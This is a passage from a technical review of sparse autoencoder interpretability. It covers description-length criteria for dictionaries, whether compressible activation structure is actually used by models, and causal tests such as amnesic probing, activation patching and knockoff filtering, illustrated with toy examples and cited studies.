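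Choosing by sparsity would give a different dictionary, with one feature for birds and another for all other animals. At most one of these is active at a time, so the average number of active features is 0.10, compared with 0.15 in the hierarchy. The description takes 0.573 bits, only slightly more than with the hierarchical code. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical code is always shorter, but for rare features the difference can be tiny, so a small change in how the code handles feature strengths or the decoder could outweigh it.

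### Two explanations for one activation

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that replacing sparsity with description length prevented undesirable splitting, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and made the explanation of an activation unique. Under sparsity, an activation can have more than one explanation even when the dictionary is fixed.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ = d₂ − 3d₁, ignoring the convention that directions have length 1. Then the activation d₁ + d₂ equals 4d₁ + d₃. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so they tie on reconstruction error and sparsity. But if people have given d₂ and d₃ different labels, the two descriptions will seem to mean different things. Ayonrinde argued in 2024 that choosing explanations by error and sparsity alone is incoherent, because the method does not define which explanation is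 correct.

Description length can break the tie. If the first feature has strength 1 on half of the inputs where it is active and strength 4 on one in sixteen, sending a strength of 1 takes 1 bit and sending a strength of 4 takes 4 bits. The first description is then 3 bits shorter, as long as d₂ and d₃ take the same number of bits to send.

I think "unique" is too strong, though, because two descriptions can still have the same length, if less often. The frequencies also come from an existing encoder, which has already chosen between such descriptions many times. If that encoder usually chose 4d₁ + d₃, strength 4 would be common and have a short code, which would favor the same choice. Someone has to fix the encoder or the frequencies before description length can give a definite answer.

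### Short descriptions can mix concepts

The two-feature dictionary in the earlier splitting example had room for both A and B. When there is less room, the dictionary that compresses best may not have a feature for either one.

Suppose A and B occur together on 8% of inputs and each occurs alone on 2%. The two vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, a feature is either fully on or off, and the dictionary can contain only one direction. A feature for A alone is active on 10% of inputs and leaves an average squared error of 0.10, because it misses every B. A feature for A + B is active on 8% and leaves an error of 0.04. The A + B feature is sparser and more accurate, and it takes 0.402 bits per input instead of 0.469.

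Mencattini and colleagues study this conflict more generally. They assume that each activation is a sum of true concept directions, and measure how far each feature is from its nearest concept. Their score is

P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cos² θᵢⱼ),

where m is the number of features and θᵢⱼ is the angle between feature i and concept j. P is zero if every feature lies along one concept, and rises as features mix several. They prove that requiring a lower P can never improve the best available trade-off between error and the number of active features. Under assumptions like those in the example, they also show that the cost of keeping concepts apart depends on how often the concepts occur together.

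The conflict also appeared during training. One small SAE had three features for four concepts and could use two at a time. Each feature started close to a single concept, but the features rotated into mixtures of concepts as the error fell. In a larger test with 20 concepts in six dimensions, stricter limits on mixing required more active features or more error.

These results measure description length by the number of active features instead of a full count of bits. Counting bits does not remove the problem, as the one-feature example shows, because frequent combinations take few bits to name. P cannot be calculated for real language models because no one has a list of their true concepts. Mencattini and colleagues tested common substitutes for P on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2, and none clearly behaved as a measure of mixing should. A computationally demanding method that asks a language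 model to explain the features did worse than much simpler ones.

### Blocks of directions in a vision model

Some concepts may need several directions. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, groups of neurons respond to curves at different angles, and SAEs learn a separate feature for each even narrower range of angles. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one block of directions that covers every angle. The block is active whenever there is a curve, and the activation strengths within it give the curve's angle.

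They used description length to compare such blocks with single directions in DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. For a dictionary of G blocks, k of them active, their code has four parts:

L(x) = log₂ C(G,k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N.

The first part identifies which k of the G blocks are active, and C(G,k) is the number of ways to choose them. The second encodes the strengths z inside those blocks, and the third encodes enough of the remaining error r to meet the tolerance. The last part is the dictionary's length divided by N, the number of tokens that share it. In a vision model, a token is a patch of the image. Because the code includes the remaining error, every dictionary has to meet the same tolerance, which avoids the unfairness in the GPT-2 comparison.

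Blocks save bits because one name covers several directions. Naming 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes 148 bits. If each block contains three directions, naming the 48 active directions separately, out of 12,288, takes 449 bits. But an active block needs a strength for each of its directions, even those that matter little on a given input.

To choose the tolerance, Fel and colleagues rounded the activations more and more coarsely and tested how well simple probes could still perform three tasks. Performance at classifying images and dividing them into regions barely fell until the rounding had removed about 20% of the variance, but depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only if the rounding removed less than about 10%. They used 20% for their main comparison and repeated it at stricter tolerances.

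Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries of three designs. In one design, the directions within a block are perpendicular, and descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block. In another, the directions are unconstrained, and the best number was one to three, so single directions were sometimes enough. The third design could use larger blocks but left more error to encode. The researchers warn that the minima are shallow, and they are more confident in the general advantage of blocks than in any exact size.

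Each comparison also holds the number of blocks fixed, so a dictionary with 4,096 blocks of three has three times as many directions as the SAE it is compared with, and can use three times as many at once. The description length accounts for the extra directions, but an SAE with more features might close part of the gap. A separate measurement gives some support for blocks of about three, because even when a block could use 16 directions, its strengths varied mainly along two to four of them on average.

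The result also depends on which shapes a feature can have. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use features that are quadratic functions of the activation, so that one feature can respond to an ellipsoidal region instead of everything on one side of a plane. They consider description length the natural measure of these features' complexity, provided a feature's length can be defined without reference to the data. The autoencoders they trained with different assumptions about shape recovered the same overall subspace of the activations but divided it into different features, so identifying the subspace does not determine how to divide it.

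### Counting features by entropy

Entropy can also give an effective number of features, which does not increase much when a dictionary contains many rarely active ones. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each feature's strength over a sample of inputs and divide by the total for all features. If these shares are pᵢ, the effective number of features is

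F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Two features with equal shares give F = 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give F = 1.38. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure, F, on 100 toy networks that squeeze 20 known features through five neurons. Estimates from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with estimates taken directly from the networks' weights. They interpret F as the number of neurons a network would need to store its features without overlap. This interpretation goes beyond Shannon's theorem, which limits only the length of a message. F leaves out the reconstruction error, the precision of the strengths and the size of the decoder, so it does not replace the full description length.

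The effective number of features, F, depends on how the sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides the activations. In one small network, F levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing under a weak penalty because features continued to split. For one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 features were active at least once, but Bereska and colleagues give the effective number as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another. They recommend comparing networks only when the SAEs have the same design and settings.

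## Is structure that compresses well structure that the model uses?

Unless the tolerance applies to the model's loss, a dictionary's description-length score depends only on a layer's activations. Replacing the later layers would then leave the score unchanged, so the score alone cannot show that the model uses what the dictionary describes.

Structure compresses well if a few bits about it rebuild much of the activation, and poorly if the same number of bits rebuild only a little. Models use some structure of each kind and leave some of each kind unused.

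| | Used | Not used |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | A yes-or-no answer that explains over half of a layer's variance | Ten copies of one coin flip |
| Costly | A second yes-or-no answer that explains about 5% of the same layer's variance | Nine separate coin flips |

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question is what value one input has, and the hard one is whether an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs, and their last layer computes both answers from the layer before it in the same way. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy answer explains over 50% of the variance in that earlier layer and the hard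 answer only around 5%.

Each answer takes one bit to send, but the bit for the easy answer removes about ten times as much squared error as the bit for the hard one. With the 7% tolerance of the GPT-2 dictionary in the previous section, a code for this layer could omit the hard answer, even though it is one of only two things the network computes.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard question first. There are also several ways to work out whether a sum is odd, and they leave different traces in the activations. The gap vanished when the researchers both trained the hard question first and counted all the information the layer held about the four inputs. A feature's share of the variance therefore depends on training history as well as on what the feature does.

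Treating all directions equally, regardless of their variance, would not help. The network has two outputs, so its last layer can depend on at most two directions in the layer before. The other directions have no effect on its answers, however much they vary.

### Regularities that later layers do not use

The ten copied flips are a made-up example, but the Apollo Research post that distinguished features of the activations from features of the model gives reasons to expect something similar in real networks.

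Suppose a network computes a function of two inputs, x and y, and every input in the data lies on a complicated curve. If both numbers are between 0 and 1 and we want them to the nearest 1/256, sending them separately takes 16 bits. If the curve has a length of 10 and the receiver knows its shape, sending a position along it takes only about 11.3 bits. The network may still treat x and y as unrelated and handle points off the curve in the same way. The saving of nearly 5 bits then reflects structure in the data that the network doesn't use. Looking at several layers together may not reveal this, because a layer that only rotates the plane preserves the curve's shape.

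Even if the network uses the curve, a dictionary may divide it in the wrong places. In the post's hypothetical example, an SAE has 500 features, each covering a tiny segment of the curve, while the later layers use 100 directions that are coarse along most of the curve and fine in a few crucial stretches. Squared error does not reflect which stretches need the finer resolution. SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2's first layer do find a set of features like the SAE's in this example, which together trace out the token's position in the text.

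Unused structure can also come from the network's own arithmetic. In a version of the post's next example, a layer has to compute x² for a number x between 0 and 10, and its ten neurons output max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and so on up to max(0, x − 9). The next layer adds the first neuron's value to twice the sum of the other nine. The result equals x² at every whole number and is never off by more than 0.25 in between. So the next layer depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron outputs, the one with weights 1, 2, 2 and so on. The nine directions perpendicular to it also contain regular functions of x, but these are by-products that don't affect the next layer.

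The activations alone don't determine which direction matters. If the next layer instead used the weights 1, 6, 12, 18 and so on up to 54, the same ten neurons would give x³ at every whole number. The two networks would use different directions, but their activations would be identical, and any given dictionary would have the same description length for both. A criterion based only on this layer would therefore give the same answer for both networks and be wrong about at least one.

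In this small case, anyone can read the direction off the next layer's weights. The post also describes a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, using an overlapping group of ten neurons for each. Each function might then have one used direction and nine unused ones. The unused directions would respond to much the same inputs as the function, so someone looking at examples could easily find them meaningful. No one knows how common such by-products are in language models. One reader tentatively replied that they did not seem to swamp existing SAEs.

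### Four objects or two properties?

In another of the post's examples, a layer represents a blue square, a red square, a blue circle or a red circle, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with one feature per object needs one active feature at a time, while an SAE with features for blue, red, square and circle needs two. The post concludes that dictionary methods will find the four objects, because that dictionary is sparser and has a shorter description.

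The claim about sparsity is correct, but whether the claim about description length holds depends on the code. Suppose the four objects are equally common and each feature is either on or off. The SAE's fixed offset can represent one of the objects, and it adds no bits to the description of each input.

| Dictionary | Average number active | Bits, each feature coded separately | Bits, all features coded jointly |
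|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects | 1 | 3.25 | 2 |
| Blue, red, square, circle | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Three objects, with blue circle as the offset | 0.75 | 2.43 | 2 |
| Red and square, with blue circle as the offset | 1 | 2 | 2 |

As in the earlier example of splitting a feature, an ideal joint code takes the same number of bits for every dictionary, here 2 because there are four equally likely objects. The code lengths differ only if the code treats the features as unrelated, as the method of Ayonrinde and colleagues does. The four objects then take 3.25 bits and the four properties take 4. If both dictionaries use the offset, the properties take 2 bits and the objects take 2.43, although the objects are still sparser. The activations are the same in every row, so the preference for one dictionary comes from the code's assumptions.

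Counting the bits for the decoder can also reverse the result. With ten colours and ten shapes, all equally common, separate coding takes 8.08 bits per input for a dictionary of 100 objects and 9.38 bits for one of 20 properties. The larger dictionary needs 80 more directions. At the 6,144 bits per direction that we used for GPT-2, the larger dictionary's total is shorter only after about 380,000 inputs.

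The post acknowledges that SAEs do not always favor combinations of properties. If three properties from each of two groups are present at once, a dictionary of pairs needs nine active features and a dictionary of single properties needs only six, so the second is sparser. The post adds that this still would not show which features the model uses.

The arrangement of the activations gives some further evidence. Shai and colleagues explain in their work on factored representations that a network needs three dimensions to track the four joint states of two properties separately, with the states at the corners of a tetrahedron. If it instead tracks each property separately, as their transformers learned to do, two perpendicular line segments are enough, and the four states lie at the corners of a rectangle.

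But a later layer can read single properties or combinations of them from either arrangement. With the rectangle, a neuron that computes max(0, red + square − 1) responds only to red squares. With the tetrahedron, a weighted sum can give the colour. So the geometry shows how the layer stores the properties, but we would have to examine later layers to learn whether the model acts on "red" or on "red square".

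### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If a dictionary's scores reflected what a model had learned to compute, they should collapse when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

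- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token

To score a feature, a language model first read some passages in which the feature was active and described the pattern. It then had to judge, from the description alone, whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature.

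In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained networks about equally well. All the main SAEs for a given model had the same dictionary size and 32 active features, so the simple formula from the previous section gives the same number of bits for trained and random networks.

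One likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most passages, and random layers preserve that sparsity. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of strengths and the columns of D are directions, multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions change but the strengths do not, so the strengths take as many bits to send as before. In toy experiments, random layers with a nonlinear step even seemed to make their inputs sparser.

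Features in random networks tended to respond to a single token, such as "trainers" or "small", while in trained networks a typical feature responded to more varied tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured this variety by the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, which distinguished trained networks from random ones when the standard scores did not.

The result shows that activations can have a short, readable description without the network having learned anything. It does not show that SAEs for trained models find nothing more, as Heap and colleagues stress, or that trained models don't use the structure they share with untrained ones. In the experiment with the two questions, a linear probe could read the easy input from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, and the trained network certainly used that input. Comparing trained and untrained networks tests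 whether training created a structure, but a model can also use structure that was there from the start.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. They built three baselines for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, kept them close to random starting values, or fixed the encoder's weights at random values. These baselines explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, and scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. On a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, the baselines scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

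They also made artificial activations by adding up, on average, 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The low recovery is a failure of training more than of description length. The true dictionary has the same size and number of active features as the learned ones but no reconstruction error, so it would have given a shorter total description if the bits for the error were also counted.

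Other scores better distinguish trained dictionaries from meaningless ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features of an image model with human-labelled concepts, and its matching scores drop sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations. This test is easier than the one with partly random SAEs, whose remaining parts had been trained, and the scores require a list of concepts in advance.

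### Used structure that a short code drops

A study of images gives an analogy for structure that matters but explains little variance. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, ranked the directions in a collection of small photographs by how much the pixels vary along them. They then trained and tested a classifier on images that kept only some of the directions. With the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, it was right 45% of the time. With the bottom directions, which explain only 20%, it was right 55% of the time. (The two sets overlap, which is why the percentages add up to more than 100.)

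A code that minimises squared error would allocate bits to the top directions first. The difference was larger for detailed photographs with busy backgrounds, and did not appear for images without a background, where the object accounts for most of the variation. In a second experiment, two autoencoders reconstructed images equally well, but a classifier was far more accurate when it used the internal summary from the one that had also been trained to classify the images.

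These experiments concern the information in images and what a new classifier can do with it, so they do not show what an existing network uses in its own activations. For language models, the closest evidence comes from studies of the part of the activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction error. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the unpredictable half stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. This half was also harder to describe sparsely. A new SAE trained on it left about 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for an SAE trained on the predictable half.

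Engels and colleagues then added each half back to the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Both halves reduced the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the part that was hard to describe briefly also affected the model's output. SAE errors seem to do about as much damage as other realistic changes. An earlier study had found that they raise the loss more than random changes of the same size, but Engels and colleagues note that this difference disappears if the random change points from one real activation towards another. These results show that something in the errors matters, but they don't identify which directions do.

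Sparsity can also favour a simple clue over the more varied content that accompanies it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) considers text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text often contains a few stock words, which one direction can represent, while the reasoning itself varies in many ways. In a simplified mathematical model, a sparse code keeps the direction for the stock words and suppresses the rest, because every small component adds to the penalty. The analysis covers an ideal sparse code, not the training of an actual SAE, and the paper presents it as a motivation for experiments.

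The extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Lampinen and colleagues use it to show how little a representation's appearance can reveal about its function. Every intermediate result is needed for the final answer, yet an observer without the key would find no pattern to compress. Such calculations are very slow, which may be one reason trained networks use simpler formats.

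### Does training favour what is cheap?

Perhaps the costly cases are exceptions, because training itself prefers solutions with short descriptions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a precise version of this idea. They treat learning from N labelled examples as choosing the predictor p with the smallest value of

L(p) + N D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor and D(p) is the average number of bits it wastes on each label compared with the true probabilities. Suppose a simple predictor takes 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a complex one takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.2. The simple one gives the shorter total up to 3,000 examples, and the complex one does after that.

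Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour also gave a clue to the answer, as did a small watermark, but a network could use the watermark only if it had memorised many arbitrary patterns. To find out which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. Networks trained on little data relied on colour and switched to the digit's shape when they had more. In a second set of experiments, the networks relied on shape first and later switched to the watermarks.

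Across settings that varied the reliability of the clues and the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory compares predictors that each use a separate set of clues, so it doesn't include one that uses a little of both.

This is good evidence that description length can predict which input features a network will use. But L(p) came from an online code, like the one Voita and Titov used for probes, so a predictor has a short description if a network learns it from few examples. The result therefore shows that how quickly networks learn each clue by itself and how well that clue predicts the labels determine which one they use when several are available. The code describes a way of predicting labels, and no one measured the description length of the activations.

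If training favours compressible solutions, the structure a network uses will tend to be compressible, but most compressible structure may still be unused. Compressibility would then be a poor guide to what matters. Suppose a network uses 1,000 features, of which 900 are compressible, and each of the 1,000 comes with nine compressible by-products that the network doesn't use. Only about 9% of the compressible features would then be used, even though 90% of the used features are compressible. These numbers are made up, and no one knows the real ones.

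The preference for simple solutions is still a reason to look first at structure with a short description. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the easy features that stand out in a network's activations do affect its behaviour. They worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and conclude that they have explained the whole network.

### Replies to the Apollo Research post

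Several readers of the post agreed with its examples but not with its pessimism. Some argued for keeping the dictionaries and adding information about downstream effects to the criterion. In the example with ten neurons, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is the list of weights 1, 2, 2 and so on, so it gives the direction the model uses. For language models, SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, like those of Braun and colleagues, apply the same idea.

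The post's writers accept this and say it was their point, since a method that needs information about what the later layers do no longer relies on the activations alone. They also doubt that existing methods of this kind solve all the problems described in the post. One researcher who had tried to optimise for sparse downstream effects, in a somewhat different setting, found the training very brittle. Another remedy is to describe the weights instead of the activations.

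A second reply is that a dictionary people can read has value even if the model divides things differently. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle", we learn that the model represents colours and shapes, and we can add the effects of the two features to get the effect of "red". The writers answered that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which represent the activations with no error. But this answer overlooks part of the reply, because people usually cannot read neurons. The reader who made this argument also doubted that SAE features are easier to read, but if they are, they tell us something that a list of neuron values does not.

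How much this helps depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a model has noticed a red object can combine the two features without needing to know how the model divides them. The features are more likely to mislead someone who wants to change the model's behaviour, because removing "red square" would not affect red circles.

Tests on language models suggest that this difference matters in practice. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores features in two Gemma 2 models by how well they match patterns in the input and how strongly they push the output towards related words. Few features scored high on both, and amplifying one that only matched the input hardly changed the model's generated text. Such a feature may still matter to the layers in between, since the score counts only its effect on a particular set of output words. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*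 (Hoang and Chatterjee, 2026) similarly found that few features changed the model's output scores in one consistent direction across prompts. Features for fixed facts usually had effects in several directions, and features for context-dependent operations had more diffuse effects. A readable description of when a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to what changing it will do.

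## How can one test whether a compressible structure is used?

Later layers may not depend on a structure in the activations, even if it has a short description. Researchers can compare the structure with what chance or an untrained network would produce, or they can intervene by removing it, replacing it with its value from another input, or forcing it on when it is absent. Tests later in this list give more control over the model but can also push it further from its behavior on ordinary inputs.

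### Comparisons with chance

The weakest test repeats a measurement where there is no learned structure to find, for example with shuffled labels or random weights, as in the experiments of Heap and colleagues. A drop in the score is evidence that training created something, but only at the level of a whole task or network. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that such controls do not show whether the trained network produces an effect at a particular place.

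A dictionary has thousands of features, so some will correlate with almost anything by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 SAE features in Pythia-70M and ran the model on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Each feature got a knockoff, an artificial variable that imitates its correlations with the other features but is generated without looking at the labels. A classifier then predicted the labels from all 1,024 variables. A feature's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

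If a feature adds nothing, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W above t. The method chooses the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1,

so that, on average, at most a tenth of the selected features are false discoveries. The threshold came out at 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed.

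The guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximated it with a Gaussian, although many SAE features are zero on most inputs. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of features carry no relevant signal, which goes too far, because a feature can also fail when there is too little data or when another feature already supplies the same information. More importantly, the labels record the sentiment of the reviews, not what the model did, so a feature can pass without the model ever using it. Enkhbayar says that the method finds associations, not causes.

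### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed early on, in *Amnesic Probing*, that a network can leave decodable information unused. They trained a linear probe to predict a property of each word from BERT's last layer, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

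| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, intact | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could tell whether a word started a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage caused by removing each property.

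The table also shows that the test becomes uninformative when it removes too many dimensions. BERT's activations have 768, so removing any 738 of them ruins word prediction. As another control, *Amnesic Probing* gives the removed property back to the model explicitly and retrains the output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for phrase starts and parts of speech, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two replacements for the repeated probing that erase a property while removing far fewer directions.

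In the phrase experiment, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, whereas in training those words are hidden. With the words hidden, accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly in the task it was trained for. It may also have used them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, and a nonlinear layer could still use information that no linear probe can find.

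Later studies found the same gap in other models. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines transformers that process strings of nested brackets. Probes can decode nesting depth and distance even on strings unlike those in training, but removing the directions the probes use has almost no effect on the models' behaviour. Copies of the same information elsewhere in the model could explain part of such a result.

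In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. The SAE features most aligned with the probe overlapped by about 12% with the features most important to the model. Ablating features important to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Ablating the same number of features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. A probe can therefore point to some features the model uses, but its weights alone do not identify which ones.

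### Replacing a value with one from another input

Removal can create activations that no input would produce. Researchers can instead run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other, which is called activation patching. They can copy the whole activation or only its value along one direction v of length 1:

a_patched = a + (v·a′ − v·a) v,

where a is the original activation and a′ comes from the other input. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) learns v by training it until the patch changes the output in the desired way.

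Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that such a patch can work through a pathway that is normally dormant. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, and the output equals b. The activation is (0, 0) on one input and (1, 0) on another. Only a distinguishes the inputs, but later layers don't use it. Changing b would change the output, even though b is the same on both inputs.

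| What we copy from the second input into the first | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The value of a | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The value of b | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The value along (1, 1)/√2 | (½, ½) | ½ |
| The value along (1, −1)/√2 | (½, −½) | −½ |

The diagonal patch changes the output, although copying everything does not. The inputs differ along the diagonal because they differ in a, but moving along the diagonal also changes b. The patch therefore turns a difference in a, which later layers don't use, into a difference in b, which they do. Someone who tried only this patch would conclude that the diagonal carries the information the network uses.

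Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2, on the task with Mary, John and the drink. They trained a DAS direction in the space of one feed-forward block's 3,072 neurons to make the model answer as if the names had swapped places. The block outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect them. Patching the direction removed 46.7% of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, while patching all 3,072 neurons widened the gap by 8%. When they discarded the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the patch removed only 13.5% of the gap.

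By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream at the same layer reversed the gap, reducing it by 140.7%. The reduction was still 127.5% after discarding the part of the direction that does not affect later components. They accept this direction as faithful to the model's computation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check can also reject a faithful direction. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal, yet the patch keeps only 20% of its effect when they discard the part of that value's direction that doesn't affect the output.

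That 20% comes from leaving the direction unscaled after discarding part of it. Discarding part of a direction shortens it, and the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the patch has its full effect, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger. The check cannot single out the faithful direction in this network either way, because the dormant-pathway direction, which mixes the first two hidden values, keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had warned that the roles of the three values are artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges them.

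Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In a separate factual-recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction may not work for other pairs. Wu and colleagues say that even a well-supported case would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

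The two sides disagree partly about terminology. A dormant pathway is a real property of the network, but the network does not use it on the inputs tested. The effect of patching everything is more informative about whether the pathway is used than the label is.

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general test. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it, as the two diagonals do in the example. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, and training that rewards a larger effect will find such parts. In six small language models, they identified 4,630 places, each a region of the sentence at one layer, where patching the whole activation had no clear positive effect. Patching along a DAS direction had a clear positive effect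 at 4,300 of them. The median effect was small, at 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. When they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation instead of maximising its own, most of the excess disappeared.

They therefore recommend reporting any learned effect next to the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. This comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is right. In the three-value network, the dormant-pathway direction has the same effect as the whole activation, so it would pass the comparison. In GPT-2, copying the whole activation has an effect of 123.6%, and the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger one. Copying the whole activation can also hide two used pathways that cancel each other, though Makelov and colleagues think it is implausible that so many layers contain such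 pairs.

### Forcing a feature on

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested dictionary features by removing them and by switching them on when the input lacked them. The main experiments use a toy network whose true features are known. It compresses 32 features into eight numbers, then reconstructs the features, and it learns to represent 22 of them well. Bal trained two SAEs on the eight numbers, each with 128 directions, which Bal calls atoms to distinguish them from the true features. The good SAE used four atoms at a time, and the degraded one used 13.

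Bal matched each true feature to the atom with the closest direction, treating opposite directions as the same. Bal then gave the network inputs containing only that feature. If the matched atom never became active, removing it could have no effect, so Bal counted the match as inert.

| Dictionary | Matches examined | Inert |
|---|---|---|
| Toy network, good SAE | 22 | 2 |
| Toy network, degraded SAE | 22 | 17 |
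| Toy network, good SAE, second run | 22 | 2 |
| Toy network, degraded SAE, second run | 18 | 3 |
| Smallest GPT-2, published SAE | 7 | 1 |

Only one of the 17 inert matches met a common standard for counting a feature as recovered, which is a cosine of at least 0.90 between the feature and an atom. According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of features passing the standard were inert, but that figure is 17 out of all 22 matches, including those that failed it. The second run controlled the randomness more tightly and counted only recovered features for the degraded SAE, and 3 of those 18 were inert. The two inert matches in the good SAE are more surprising, because their cosines were above 0.999 in both runs.

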